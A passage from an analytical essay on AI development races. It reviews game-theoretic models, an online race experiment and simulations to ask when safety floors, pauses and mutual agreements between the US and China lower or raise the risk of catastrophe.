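The estimates so far treat the follower's caution as fixed. But a follower that sees the leader slow down might drop its own tests to overtake it, or might feel less pressure and keep them. Either response could change the chance of catastrophe far more than a few days' delay changes the lead. There is little evidence on how real developers respond, so the argument rests mostly on mathematical models of races, which differ on the direction of the effect.

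### Why the leader is only as safe as its lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work extends. Each team has a fixed capability and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to its team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone, whatever precautions the losers took.

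A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The earlier example of a month's extra testing had an enmity of 0.6, since it scored a safe win by the follower at 40 out of 100.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − *L*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *L* to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the follower undercuts the leader if

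*s* − *L* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *L*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

*s* = *L*/*e*,

or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. The model also has equilibria in which the leader is less careful, but they require the follower to cut its safety so far that it would regret winning.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the lead halves to 0.2, its safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 percent.

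This result supports the opponents of regulation when a rule takes up time without making anything safer. A rule that used up 2.5 percent of the lead, about what the earlier estimates give for a mild safety law, would raise the risk from 50 to 51.25 percent. But these percentages can't be applied to the United States and China. A lead of 0.4 means an advantage equal to 40 percent of the speed a developer would give up to be completely safe. If complete safety set a developer back a year, the measured American lead of roughly half a year would be about 0.5, but nobody knows how long the delay would be, or whether developers could achieve complete safety at all.

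Lower enmity makes the race safer. In the example, reducing it from 0.8 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 50 to 33 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how competitors could lower enmity by agreeing to share the prize. Suppose every team promises to donate half of its winnings to causes that all the teams value 80 percent as much as their own winnings. By the paper's formula, the effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, because losing is now less bad, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The proposal was designed for firms, and two rival governments would find it much harder to make such a promise credible.

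More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, the average risk is 59 percent with two teams and 79 percent with five, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability.

### A safety floor for the leader alone

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider regulation, so the following results are not in their paper. They come from adding a legal minimum for safety to its model. The enmity stays at 0.8 and the lead at 0.4, but the law requires the leader to choose a safety of at least *f*, while the follower may choose any level.

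A floor *f* below 0.5 has no effect, because the leader is already safer than that. Once the floor passes 0.5, the leader can no longer lower its safety enough to deter the follower from undercutting it. The follower then wins with a safety just under *f* − 0.4, or about 0.1, and the risk jumps from 50 to about 90 percent. Raising the floor further reduces the risk again, because the follower doesn't need to cut safety as much to win.

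If the floor binds both, the follower can't go below *f*, so the leader can choose *f* + 0.4 and still win.

| Safety floor | Winner if the floor binds the leader alone | Risk if it binds the leader alone | Risk if it binds both (the leader wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Leader | 50% | 30% |
| Just above 0.5 | Follower | 90% | 10% |
| 0.7 | Follower | 70% | 0% |
| 0.9 | Follower | 50% | 0% |
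| 1 | Follower | 40% | 0% |

A safety floor on both the leader and the follower lowers the risk once the floor exceeds 0.1, and it never raises the risk. The whole benefit comes from constraining the follower. A floor on the follower alone would lower the risk just as much, because the leader would use the extra room to be safer even without a floor of its own.

The strictest one-sided floor also lowers the risk of disaster, from 50 to 40 percent, but the leader loses the race. The value of the outcome to the leader, measured on its own scale, falls from 0.5 to 0.12. A government would want such a rule if it cared only about avoiding disaster, but not if it also wanted to win.

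A bigger lead doesn't necessarily make a strict one-sided rule safer. With a lead of 0.2, requiring complete safety of the leader lowers the risk from 75 to 20 percent. With a lead of 0.6, it raises the risk from 25 to 60 percent, because a follower that cut a lot of safety to get ahead overtakes a leader that would have been fairly careful. In general, the rule lowers the risk only if the lead is less than *e*/(1 + *e*), which is 0.44 here. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader is already completely safe and the rule has no effect.

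The jump to 90 percent depends on some strong assumptions, including that the leader has already used up its whole lead on safety, so any extra burden puts it behind. American developers don't seem to be in that position, since no Chinese developer overtook OpenAI during its September pause. A leader that has some of its lead left could meet a higher minimum safety standard without losing first place.

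The result also requires the leader to stay at its legal minimum, close behind the follower, after it can no longer win. If the leader could convincingly commit to complete safety instead, the follower could win with a safety of 0.6, and the risk would be 40 percent at any floor above 0.5. The most important assumption is that the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

### How much a small advantage decides

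Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that last assumption. In their model luck plays a part, and the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *d* is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At a decisiveness of 5, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning. At 50, the same advantage gives more than 99 percent. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners buys a larger share of the prize.

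Decisiveness also determines whether the one-sided floor backfires. The next table adds the floor to their model, again as an extension, with the same enmity and lead as before.

| Floor on the leader alone | Risk at decisiveness 5 | Leader's chance of winning | Risk at decisiveness 50 | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 67% | 56% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 67% | 69% | 31% |
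| 0.8 | 32% | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 43% | 6% |

In the less decisive race, the leader already chooses a safety of 0.69, so a floor of 0.6 does nothing. Higher floors lower the risk at every step. The follower becomes slightly safer than it was without the rule, because it has a better chance of winning and so more to lose if it causes a disaster. The leader's chance of winning falls, but not to zero. In the very decisive race, the floor of 0.6 takes away most of the leader's chance of winning and raises the risk by 13 points. With these values of enmity and lead, moderate floors start to do harm at a decisiveness somewhere between 20 and 30.

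Whether a one-sided rule raises the danger depends heavily on the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage is worth. Arbel and Tokson deny that AI competition has a finish line, so they are in effect describing a race of low decisiveness. In Krishnan's worst case, where AI systems improve themselves and China is close behind, decisiveness would be very high. The finding that a one-sided rule can backfire therefore applies to Krishnan's case but hardly at all to the race Arbel and Tokson describe.

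Emery-Xu and colleagues also study what competitors know about each other, which matters because many safety rules require disclosure. If capabilities are public, two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. On balance, they find that public capabilities are safer than secret ones, except in very decisive races. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. In their model with two teams, an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk is 37.5 percent in that case, 63 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 59 percent if each knows both.

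The race for the atomic bomb shows how harmful a mistaken belief about a rival can be. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged delay. The American government pressed on, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Germany turned out not to be close. Today's AI laws probably do little to change what each side believes about the other's progress, because SB 53 makes developers publish safety policies, and both sides can already see from public benchmarks roughly how far apart they are.

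Another result is that the race becomes more dangerous the more safety depends on the eventual loser's precautions as well as the winner's. This is because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. Regulating only the leader does less good in that case, since more of the danger comes from the unregulated side.

### When a closer race is safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a shorter lead either makes the race more dangerous or leaves the danger unchanged. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, describes a model in which a shorter lead may also make the race safer. In this model, states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks, and the side that is behind may gamble by deploying it.

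If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower avoids the risky technology until it catches up, so a rule that helps it catch up adds to the danger. If the two sides are highly hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower is willing to cut corners to gain an advantage while it is behind. Once it catches up, it has less reason to take risks, and the shared risk falls.

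China is about half a year behind, which suggests that it is a capable follower. It is harder to say how hostile the two governments are in the model's sense. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" implies that losing would be a disaster, and if Beijing sees the contest the same way, enmity is high. Anyone who believes this can't assume that a longer American lead is safer, because a desperate follower may be the greater danger. They might still want the lead in order to win.

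*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that when competitors are holding back the riskiest technologies, risk compensation may partly or wholly cancel the benefit of making those technologies safer, because people take more risks once each risk is smaller. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and no state will accept more than 10 percent. Nobody deploys it, so it poses no risk. Safety research then cuts the chance to 8 percent, a state deploys the system, and the risk to everyone rises from zero to 8 percent.

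OpenAI's decision to shelve the unreliable GPT-6.1 Astra shows where this could happen. If a rule led to better methods of control, a model like it might become fit for release, and its remaining faults would then reach the public. Releasing it could still be worthwhile because people would also get its benefits, but some of those sharing the risk would have no part in the decision. If competitors are already deploying a dangerous system, the same methods make it less dangerous, unless the competitors respond by deploying something worse.

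### When rules and sanctions reduce welfare

A rule can also lower the risk and still leave people worse off, if they lose more from the precautions than they would have lost from the accidents prevented. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens. In its model, developers choose between safe work and unsafe work that is *v* times as fast. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. Developers tend to copy whatever strategy earns the most.

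When the prize is large and close, its value per unit of time outweighs everything else. If everyone works unsafely, they earn *v* times as much per unit of time but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Safe work is therefore better for the group if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

Individual developers need a higher risk than that to deter them, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. If it works unsafely, it wins everything in the first case and half in the second. If it works safely, it wins half in the first case and nothing in the second. Before speed and setbacks enter the calculation, unsafe work thus pays three times as much, and developers choose safety on their own only if

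*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the probability of a setback are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safe work but unsafe work spreads. At a probability of 0.5, the unsafe outcome is worth 25 percent less than the safe one, and a rule could recover the difference. Above 0.78, developers work safely without a rule. Below 0.33, unsafe work is better for the group as well as for each developer, and at a probability of 0.1, forcing everyone to work safely would cut their average earnings by about a quarter.

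The prize also has to be close. If it is very far off, the ordinary profits of each round matter more, and the thresholds change. Han and colleagues find that, under some conditions in these slow races, encouraging risk-taking would raise welfare.

Their measure of welfare is the developers' average earnings. They report that the zones stay the same when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the model leaves out people outside the race. It would put a 30 percent chance that a product fails and a 30 percent chance of losing control of an AI system in the same zone, where regulation does harm. The first risk may be worth taking for speed, but the second is not. So the result is a good argument against treating ordinary commercial risks as catastrophes, but a poor argument against rules aimed at catastrophes.

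Competitors can also enforce safety themselves. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a careful developer that can slow down a careless one but loses some of its own speed in doing so. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the careless developer, and the prize is large enough, careful developers who use it prevail throughout the dilemma zone. Where risk-taking benefits the group, the same sanction holds back useful work. Rewards that speed up careful developers avoid this problem in several of the cases Han and colleagues examine.

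America's chip controls slow Chinese developers and cost Nvidia sales, as such a sanction would, but they apply however carefully a Chinese company works. They therefore give it no reason to be careful, unlike the sanction in the model, which follows an unsafe choice and stops if the developer becomes careful. The controls may lengthen the American lead, which is a separate benefit.

### Weak rules for downstream firms

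Some laws regulate the businesses that adapt or use general AI models but not the developers of those models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that this can make the final product less safe. In the paper's model, one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. Each can make the product safer, at a cost that rises with the square of the safety it adds. The companies share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the finished product.

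In the simplest numerical case, with revenue split equally, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches a safety of 0.5. If the law requires the second company to deliver at least 0.4, the first can stop spending on safety, because it knows the second must make up the difference. The second does so, since a small profit is better than none, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the product's safety falls to 0.4, lower than it would be with no law.

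The paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this case. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor at or above 0.5 can't backfire because it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that a range of floors is harmful however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

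Rules for both companies can do much better. If the law requires 0.5 from the first and a final level of 1 from the second, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do its part until the law guaranteed it.

Colorado's new act doesn't create this problem, because it sets no minimum level of safety that a model's developer could leave its customers to reach. The result is more relevant to a future law that sets such a minimum for hospitals or banks and exempts the companies whose models they use. The model behind this result includes no rival country, so it can show how such a law would affect safety but not how it would affect the race.

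### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a race game online. They recruited 471 participants, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, helped fund the work.

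Each participant ran a company that raced against one other company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied split it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time.

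The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered hypotheses. People with a maximum risk of 60 percent and people with a maximum of 90 percent both chose the unsafe option in about 56 percent of rounds. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how often they did so. The group with a 10 percent maximum chose the unsafe option in 64 percent of rounds, though one caption in the paper reverses the difference. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other groups, so something other than the risk may explain part of the difference.

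The findings about competition come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that participants responded to their opponent's last move. If a participant had last played safe and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 to 90 percent. Someone who would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time.

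The effect in the title is weaker. When both players had last chosen the safe option, being one step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by 34 percent in one version of the full analysis, enough to raise a person's chance of choosing it from 50 to 57 percent. That estimate was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and the other version's estimate of 27 percent was not (*p* = 0.113). After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, in which people who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose the unsafe option again. "Falling behind drives unsafe development" therefore overstates the finding.

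Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. Players fall behind by playing safe, so a player who is behind is more likely to be a cautious person, while one who is ahead has usually taken risks already. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round on the next.

Under the game's rules, a single unsafe move could decide the race. Two players who always chose the safe option would earn an average of 59 points each in a nine-round race. If only one of them made a single unsafe move, that player would win by half a step and could expect about 99 points, even in the 90 percent group. Few real contests between AI developers are decided by such a small difference. The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake.

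Still, how participants responded to their opponent's last move matters for one-sided rules. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a follower will exploit any caution it can profit from. The participants often answered caution with caution, even though an unsafe move always had a higher payoff in that round. If governments behaved the same way, a rule that kept American developers careful might make Chinese ones more careful too, as Alexander hopes. The experiment didn't test this directly, because no group had one player whom the rules forced to play safe. Such a group would be easy to add and would show whether people reciprocate caution they know is compulsory.

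The table lists what would have to be true for each effect to be good or bad. As above, *L* is the lead, *e* is enmity, *v* is the speed of unsafe work and *p* is the probability of a setback.

| Model or study | What changes | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader's lead shrinks | Never | Whenever the new lead is smaller than the enmity |
| Extension of the same model | A safety floor binds the leader alone | The floor is above *L* + *L*/*e* (0.9 in the example), though the leader loses the race | The floor is between *L*/*e* and *L* + *L*/*e* (0.5 and 0.9) |
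| Extension of the same model | A safety floor binds both sides | The floor is above *L*/*e* − *L* (0.1) | Never |
| Extension of Emery-Xu and colleagues | A moderate floor binds the leader alone | Small advantages decide little | Small advantages decide almost everything |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each side's capability becomes public instead of private | The race is not very decisive | The race is very decisive |
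| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | The follower catches up | Hostility is high and the follower was already capable | Hostility is moderate, or the follower was weak |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | A risky technology becomes safer | Competitors were already using it | Competitors were holding it back and now deploy it |
| Han and colleagues (2019) | A rule requires safe work when the prize is close | *p* is between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*) | *p* is below 1 − 1/*v* |
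| Han and colleagues (2020) | Careful developers slow down careless ones | Unsafe work spreads although it harms the group | Fast, risky work benefits the group |
| Laufer and colleagues | A safety floor binds the downstream company alone | The floor is above the level the companies would reach without it | The floor is somewhat below that level |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A player falls behind | After the player's own unsafe move, on uncertain estimates | After both players chose the safe option, on weak evidence |

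## Rules that bind one side and rules that bind both

Pollution laws usually stop at a border, so environmental economists have long studied what happens when a rule binds only some of the competitors. If a state makes its own power stations pay for their emissions, they produce less, and stations outside the state sell more to the same customers. Economists call this leakage. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Meredith Fowlie, 2009) showed that total emissions can be higher than with no rule if the regulated producers were the cleaner ones.

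Suppose the regulated stations cut their output by one unit and the unregulated ones replace a share *s* of it. If the regulated stations emit *r* tonnes per unit and the others emit *u*, total emissions rise when

*su* > *r*.

In the textbook case, where producers compete by choosing how much to sell and demand falls in a straight line as price rises, *n* unregulated producers replace *n*/(*n* + 1) of the output that regulated producers cut. One unregulated producer replaces half, so it must be more than twice as dirty as the regulated producers for total emissions to rise. Four replace 80 percent, so they must be more than 25 percent dirtier. For California's electricity, Fowlie estimated that a rule exempting producers in other states would still reduce emissions despite leakage, but by only about a third as much as a complete rule would.

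The claim that American safety rules help China has the same structure, with the risk of catastrophe in place of emissions. If American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, and Chinese developers make the progress that the Americans give up, the world could become more dangerous. Some American start-ups have already switched to cheaper Chinese models, which is something like leakage among users. A rule that raised the price of American models would presumably lead more start-ups to switch.

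The comparison is weaker for the development of frontier models. When a Californian power station closes, its rivals gain customers and have a reason to burn more fuel. When an American developer slows down, its Chinese rivals have less to copy, so their progress slows too. They couldn't freely spend revenue from new customers on the advanced chips they lack. Timing also matters much more for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether a power station emits it in March or in June, while a month's delay in AI development can make a catastrophe more or less likely depending on when the delay happens.

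### Why the timing of a delay matters

Gan has simulated this with a model of a takeoff, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader completes the takeoff in 18 months, using half its compute for research, 5 percent for safety and the rest for customers. The AI already in use and the training of a stronger one each pose some danger at every moment, and safety research reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

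If the follower is ignored, a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A monthly risk ceiling for the leader, which slows development whenever the danger reaches a set level, lowers that chance to 65 percent. A lag rule, which makes the leader's researchers work with a model several months older than the newest one, lowers it from 75 to 68 percent.

Gan then adds a follower that starts six months behind, races throughout and gains safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate. Without any rule, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent. The ceiling raises it to 97 percent and the lag rule raises it to 87 percent. Several other rules lower it.

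| Rule for the leader | Global risk | Begins with the leader's AI | Begins with the follower's AI | Global risk if the follower's danger continues after the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Lag on models used in research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Safety gets 25% of compute, research keeps 50% | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
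| Research limited to 2.5%, safety stays at 5% | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
| Research limited to 5%, safety gets 25% | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Research limited to 0.85%, safety gets 25% | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| 12-month pause, research compute goes to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |

The middle columns count whichever catastrophe comes first, and rounding explains why some rows don't add up exactly.

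The ceiling backfires because it delays the leader near the end of the race. Three-quarters of the danger lies in the second half of the capability scale. A leader at full speed crosses that half in about three months, and the race ends while the follower is still at a safer level. The ceiling makes the crossing take much longer, which gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level by copying. The follower has less safety knowledge and no ceiling of its own, and for some months either country could cause the disaster.

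A pause at the start has the opposite effect. The follower is still below the level at which it poses any danger in the model. The leader moves its research compute into safety, and by the time it restarts, the danger at each later level is about 11 percent of what it would have been without what it learned during the pause. If all the compute goes to customers instead, the figure is about 60 percent. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the leader works faster when it resumes. It finishes in month 23 instead of month 18, so a 12-month pause delays it by about five months. These percentages and the length of the delay follow from Gan's formulas.

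That pause uses up the whole lead, and the leader gets ahead again only because its research is much faster. Keeping some months of that lead would require a shorter pause, which would increase the risk.

Slowing down too much can also raise the risk. Limiting research to 5 percent of compute, with a quarter for safety, nearly halves the global risk. Limiting it to 0.85 percent stretches the takeoff to 47 months, and the risk rises back to 67 percent, nearly all of it from the follower. The leader still finishes ahead, but an unrestrained rival has been close behind it for years.

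Under the rule in the fourth row of the table, the leader moves a fifth of its total compute from customers to safety. It loses revenue, but its research continues at full speed and its lead is the same as in the race without rules. A country worried about losing its lead should find this rule the easiest to accept, although it leaves the risk at 57 percent.

In these simulations the follower never reacts to the leader, so the harm from the ceiling comes entirely from the delay. Under the one-sided safety floor discussed above, by contrast, the rival drops its tests when it sees an opening.

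No rule in force in America resembles the ceiling. The closest proposal is the Frontier Act, which would let officials suspend a company's development when a catastrophe is imminent. Such an order would come late by design, since officials could not issue it until the danger was plain. Gan did not simulate the bill, and an official who saw a particular disaster coming would hardly allow it in order to protect a lead. But his results suggest that a legislature that expects to need a long halt should impose it early.

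Gan says these percentages describe a scenario and are not estimates, and his paper is a preprint that no journal has peer-reviewed. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's companion paper cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff. The results also depend on the inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time to begin a pause is month 15, still well before the dangerous stretch, and the pause leaves a risk of 49 percent instead of 29. The finding that a late delay can be worse than none deserves more confidence than any of the figures, because it requires only that the danger grows steeply with capability and that a less careful rival is close behind.

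### If the follower's danger outlasts the race

Gan's main results assume that the race ends for both countries when the first one finishes. For that to happen, the winner would have to use its AI to make the loser's AI safe or stop its development. Gan calls this an assumption about the world that his model doesn't establish. Arbel and Tokson would presumably reject it.

In the last column of the table, the follower also continues until it finishes, and the global risk without any rule is 99 percent. The ceiling leaves that risk unchanged and the lag rule lowers it slightly, so neither does harm any longer. The 12-month pause, previously the best choice, now helps very little. The best choice is now the slowest option, with 0.85 percent for research, which lowers the risk to 67 percent. Finishing quickly no longer protects anyone, while a leader that takes 47 months gives the follower time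 to accumulate safety knowledge before it reaches the dangerous levels.

The follower's own safety work then matters most. If the follower learned about safety at the leader's normal rate, the risk after the 12-month pause would be 62 percent instead of 94 percent. If the follower kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety discoveries, the risk would be 47 percent. In a race without pauses, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent, because the follower has too little time to use the discoveries. A one-sided pause therefore reduces risk much more when the leader also publishes its safety research freely.

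To judge whether a rule will backfire, a legislator therefore needs a view on what happens after somebody wins. A legislator who thinks the first superintelligence will permanently decide the outcome has good reason to fear a late slowdown, but one who expects China to build its own a year later regardless has much less reason to fear it and more reason to care how safely China builds it.

### One firm, all domestic firms

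A rule can also bind only one side within a country. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, leaves out foreign rivals and asks why three domestic laboratories race when all would be safer going slowly. A catastrophe at any one ruins all three, but the first to arrive has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. If one rule set the same speed for all *N* laboratories, they would gain from a further month of delay as long as *V* was greater than the monthly discount rate *d*, the cost of waiting for their profits. A laboratory that chooses for itself accepts the month only if

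*V* ≥ *Nd* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves its odds and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. In Gan's main case there are three laboratories, *d* is 0.25 percent, *κ* is 7.5 percent and *π* is one half. A common rule would therefore accept another month if it reduced the danger by 0.25 percent, while a racing laboratory demands about 8.3 percent, 33 times as much.

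The three laboratories each put 50 percent of their compute into research, and the risk is 75 percent. If one of them cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If a rule holds all three to 0.06 percent, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent. A laboratory that cuts back alone therefore reduces the risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule does, and it probably loses the prize.

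The model partly supports Sacks's view that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves, since two laboratories race much less than three. They put 11 percent of their compute into research, and the risk is 53 percent, still far above the 6 percent under a common rule. A voluntary pledge would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. An agreement between competitors to slow down could also raise antitrust questions, which a law that set the pace for everyone would avoid.

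The White House accord of September 2026 asks six companies for internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It has no penalties and does not limit speed, so in the model it would not slow the race. Its audits could still reduce risk by raising safety efforts, but this would have a side effect. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, going faster would seem safer, and each would raise research from 50 to 75 percent, the most it could. The risk would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed. Gan's two-country simulation of a safety requirement leaves out this reaction because it holds research at 50 percent.

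Publishing every discovery immediately would also end the domestic race, because nobody could get ahead, but foreign rivals would read the discoveries too. Domestic rules that look best in isolation generally have this problem of helping foreign rivals. In the two-country simulation, a country that held its research to 0.06 percent would lose its lead after about 14 months. When the foreign rival is taken into account, the best limit on research alone is 2.5 percent, which carries the 57 percent risk shown in the table above.

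| Who slows down | Foreign follower | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Left out | 75% |
| One of three domestic laboratories | Left out | 57% |
| All three domestic laboratories | Left out | 6% |
| Nobody | Races | 80% |
| All domestic laboratories, by the best limit on research alone | Races | 57% |
| Both countries, by a 12-month pause | Pauses too | 27% |
| Both countries, by a 24-month pause | Pauses too | 7% |
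| Both countries, by a 36-month pause | Pauses too | 2.3% |

### How long a mutual pause could last

A 12-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 27 percent, barely better than the 29 percent for a one-sided pause, but a mutual pause can last longer. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead, whereas two countries that pause together keep the same distance between them as long as both comply. These figures again assume that the first arrival ends the danger. If it doesn't, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

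Each country would still be tempted to continue in secret. Gan models this as a game with invented payoffs. Each side gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A side that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other side finds out in time, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* ≤ 2.5,

which gives a *p* of at least 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't need to be certain of catching a cheat, although at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed two times out of three.

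Inspectors have to detect a secret programme before the follower catches up, and they have less time as the pause goes on, because chips keep accumulating and a programme that starts later moves faster. Catching up would take the follower 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. Keeping the chance of detection at 32 percent therefore takes more and more inspectors, until they cost more than the pause is worth to the countries that pay for them. In Gan's example this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if inspections cost half as much, but it could not begin if they cost twice as much. At the original cost, it could last 25.5 months if both sides also promised to do equal amounts of safety research and inspectors verified this.

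These dates depend heavily on the assumed risks. Gan chose lower risks for the game than for his simulation, including a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, rather than 80 percent. At 80 percent, the threat to resume racing isn't believable at first, because a country that discovered cheating would rather wait than join such a dangerous race. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, and the cost of inspections ends the agreement after about ten. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead, countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only a few days. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified American–Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040. None of Gan's examples with a three-year pause supports anything near five years, though cheaper inspections would help.

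Rivals have less time to respond when their compute is more equal. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement to work at the original cost of inspections. America's compute advantage therefore makes a pause easier to police in this model, and chip controls that preserve the advantage could support an agreement as well as help America in a race. Beijing might reply that it has no reason to sign a treaty whose stability depends on China staying behind.

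### Stopping only if the rival stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but thought it would be very hard to reach an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange and work out when two firms would each want to pause if the other did too.

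In the model's simplest case, a firm's profits grow at a rate *α* while it develops its AI and shrink at a rate *β* while its rival does. A disaster that ends all profits arrives at a rate *λ* while either firm is advancing the frontier. A firm whose rival has stopped can remove the danger by stopping too, so it stops if *λ* is greater than *α*. If the rival continues, the firm would give up its growth by stopping and the danger would remain. When *λ* exceeds *α*, each firm therefore wants to stop only if the other does.

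If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the problem solves itself. Either can stop, knowing that its rival will notice and do the same. When the news takes time, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. If the news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, although both would have preferred to stop. That outcome becomes possible when the average delay is longer than

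(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*dα*),

where *d* is again the discount rate. In the paper's example, *d* is 0.1, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25 and *λ* is 1, which gives a limit of 15 periods. If *λ* is only 0.6, the limit is 7. More dangerous technology makes cooperation easier, because a firm has more to gain from getting its rival to stop.

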